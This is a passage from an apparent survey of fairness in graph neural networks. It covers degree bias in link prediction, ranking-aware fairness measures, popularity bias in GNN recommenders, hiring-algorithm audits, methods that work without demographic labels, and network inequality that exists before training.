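Whether the bonus makes a network more unequal depends on how a platform uses the scores. If new links form in proportion to the scores, a member with n = 25 gains 2.5 links for each one that a member with n = 4 gains. Once the poorly connected member has gained two links, the two members have n = 30 and n = 6. The difference has grown from 21 to 24, but the ratio has fallen from 6.25 to 5. If the platform shows only the top of each list, nearly all the members it suggests are well connected, and the ratio grows too.

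A platform that cannot retrain its model could divide each score by a power of √(nᵢnⱼ). Subramonian and colleagues suggest this but do not test it.

### Pairs of groups and places in a list

The usual comparison between within-group and cross-group links can miss large differences between the groups. Suppose a model predicts links for 60 percent of pairs within group A, 20 percent of pairs within group B and 40 percent of mixed pairs. If A and B are the same size, the within-group average is 40 percent, equal to the rate for mixed pairs, so the parity gap is zero.

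Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, object to this measure for that reason and because it ignores the order of a ranked list. Two lists with the same number of A–A and B–B pairs count as equally fair, even if one puts every B–B pair at the bottom, where few people look. Their replacement compares the mix of pair types with a target mix at each point down the list. Differences near the top count most, with a weight of 1 at first place, 0.5 at third and 0.25 at fifteenth.

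MORAL leaves message passing unchanged and reorders the output of separately trained link predictors so that each type of pair gets its share of the visible places. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (August 2026), an independent check, corrected the code and confirmed that the parity gap can hide differences in exposure between pair types and that MORAL reduces them. The parity gap and the measure of these differences both concern exposure, so neither counts the real links that a model misses in each group.

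### Films and music

In a recommender system, the nodes are users and items, and a link means that a user rated a film or listened to an artist. Message passing gives each user the average of their items and each item the average of its users. With square-root weights, the earlier argument applies to items too, so a film with 400 ratings has its average scaled by a factor ten times that of a film with four. Training may remove this effect, because many recommenders learn a separate starting vector for each item and can make those of popular items shorter.

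*A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (Chizari, Shoeibi and Moreno-García, 2022) compared three GNN recommenders (NGCF, LightGCN and SGL) with four other kinds, using 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from LastFM. The long tail of rarely chosen items contains 87 percent of the films and 90 percent of the artists.

The next table gives their results for lists of ten recommendations. Recall is the share of a user's actual choices that the list contains, coverage is the share of all items that appear in at least one user's list, and popularity is the average number of past interactions per recommended item.

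| | Films: recall | Films: coverage | Films: popularity | Music: recall | Music: coverage | Music: popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMF | 0.21 | 20% | 252 | 0.07 | 2% | 342 |
| NeuMF | 0.23 | 36% | 212 | 0.15 | 6% | 157 |
| ItemKNN | 0.22 | 24% | 250 | 0.16 | 23% | 132 |
| NNCF | 0.24 | 25% | 218 | 0.12 | 5% | 185 |
| NGCF (GNN) | 0.25 | 25% | 255 | 0.18 | 6% | 155 |
| LightGCN (GNN) | 0.18 | 7% | 312 | 0.19 | 9% | 148 |
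| SGL (GNN) | 0.25 | 31% | 209 | 0.20 | 10% | 114 |

Chizari and colleagues conclude that GNNs give better recommendations but amplify popularity bias, with SGL as the exception. The film results partly support this. Across all users, LightGCN recommended only about 118 of the 1,682 films, and NGCF's choices were more popular than those of all four non-GNN methods. But on the music data, each GNN recommended less popular artists than three of the four non-GNN methods and was more accurate than all four. The comparison also leaves out how popular the items in users' histories were, so it cannot show whether any method amplified the bias in the data or repeated it.

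They also tested whether predicted scores differ between men and women. The GNNs had less gender bias than the other models on the film data and about the same on the music data, and SGL had the least on both. This measure again reflects how much scores depend on the group, so a service could give men and women similar scores and still recommend films that women like less.

### Audits of working systems

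In the GNN fairness studies discussed so far, researchers tested models they had trained themselves on public or synthetic data. No lender, court or platform relied on those models' predictions, so the studies don't report error rates by group for any GNN in use.

For comparison, hiring algorithms have had a large independent audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, covers 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 US employers, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, which the paper does not describe as GNNs. By the standards of US employment law, 25.9 percent of the applications from Black applicants and 14.7 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged their group.

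Earlier research that pooled all of a vendor's data had found little disadvantage, but averaging over positions can hide it. If 50 percent of white and 30 percent of Black applicants pass the screening for one position, and the rates are reversed for another of the same size, the combined rates are equal. An audit of a GNN that averages over districts or products could miss disparities in the same way.

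Even this audit measures only who passes the screen, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Bommasani and colleagues describe themselves as the only group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms independently at scale, and they name access to data as the obstacle to such studies.

### When nobody records the group

A firm that wants to audit itself often lacks data on the sensitive attribute. Wang, Liu and colleagues give two reasons in *fairGNN-WOD* (2025). People who fear discrimination may withhold the attribute, as some women do when they apply for software jobs, and according to the paper, US consumer credit rules bar lenders from asking for it.

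Some methods estimate missing attributes from the people who disclosed theirs. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) points out that advantaged groups may disclose more often. If a population is half men and half women, and 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women state their gender, four in five known cases are men, and a model trained on them will tend to guess "man".

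fairGNN-WOD assumes that nobody discloses anything. It works in two stages:

1. A variational autoencoder, a model that looks for hidden variables that could have produced the data, infers a two-valued group from the features and links. A penalty keeps the hidden variables independent of the label, so that the model does not, for example, class everyone who got a loan as a man.
2. A GNN splits each person's representation into several parts and finds those that predict the inferred group. It masks the group information in these parts and penalises any covariance between the inferred group and the prediction.

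This procedure does not ensure that the inferred group matches the attribute that matters, since the strongest division in a network may be region, profession or wealth. Wang, Liu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that used social ties, but they do not report how often their own inferred groups match the real ones. The penalty in the first stage can make the match worse, because where lenders have discriminated, the true attribute depends on the label, while the penalty discourages the inferred attribute from depending on it.

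They hid the attributes during training and used them only to measure the result. On the two Pokec networks, ΔSP fell from 7.5 and 8.4 points for a GCN to 2.8 on both, with almost no change in ranking score. These are favourable cases because the links nearly reveal the region. On Credit, ΔSP fell from 11.7 to 3.6 points and accuracy from 78.1 to 75.4 percent. If 78 percent of the test labels are positive, as in the whole dataset, the published accuracy and F1 score imply that the model approved about 99 percent of people. Ye and colleagues found the same near-universal approval in other fairness methods.

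A simpler approach avoids having to guess which group each node belongs to. Zhu and Chen (2023), in *The Devil is in the Data*, found that models trained on only the features or only the links were fairer but less accurate than models trained on both. They use several of these partial models to guide the training of a model that uses both. *Grad2Fair*, which uses gradient-based weights, also doesn't need group labels.

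None of these methods replaces the real attribute in an audit. Suppose two groups are the same size and a firm guesses membership correctly for 80 percent of people in each, with mistakes unrelated to the outcome. The gap between the guessed groups is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true gap, so a true error gap of ten points is measured as six points.

### Inequality that exists before training

Even an audit with complete data takes the network and the labels as given. Karimi (2026), in *From Network Inequality to Network Fairness*, criticises fairness research for treating networks as a fixed background and focusing almost entirely on how outcomes are distributed. Using academic hiring as its example, the article identifies ten network effects that distort the relation between what a decision maker intends to measure and what can be observed.

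*Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) finds that a candidate's position among co-authors helps to predict the prestige of their first faculty job, even after accounting for PhD rank and productivity, especially at the top. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2026) finds that, among 5,670 computer science faculty in the United States, socially disadvantaged groups hold less influential positions in the co-author network, which affects where PhD graduates find jobs. In *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021), models came closest to the observed differences in visibility when departments hired from each university in proportion to the number of its graduates they already employed.

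These inequalities can arise without anyone intending them. In a model by the economist Chika Okafor, summarised in a policy brief from Northwestern IPR (2025), all workers have the same ability and employers ignore race, but members of a small minority still get fewer referrals because people mostly know others like themselves. Ranking algorithms can pass such differences on without learning from any labels. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espin-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found that two such algorithms reduced a minority's share of the top ranks when the majority linked mainly to itself, and increased it when the majority linked mainly outside its group.

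Karimi argues that network biases are not inherently harmful or beneficial. A co-author who worked closely with a candidate may know things about her ability that her publication list does not show. But their co-authorship link may only reflect that her university could afford to employ a famous professor. Karimi argues that whether a committee may use the link depends on the whole decision process, including how fair the procedure is as well as its outcome, and on the views of the people it affects.

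Neither GNN fairness measure can distinguish these two cases. Reducing the error gap to zero leaves in place any advantage already present in past appointments, and forcing ΔSP to zero might discard what the co-author knows. Karimi's standard avoids both mistakes but is harder to apply because it depends on facts that are in neither the graph nor the labels.

It also matters whether a remedy changes people's real contacts or only the model's copy of the network. The study of computer science faculty proposes new collaborations, for instance through a national fellowship programme. Cinardi and Karimi (2026), in *Inequality of opportunities creates structural marginalization in networks*, conclude from a mathematical model that extra links alone are not enough and that disadvantaged groups also need resources. Methods that drop or reweight links inside a GNN change only the model's copy.
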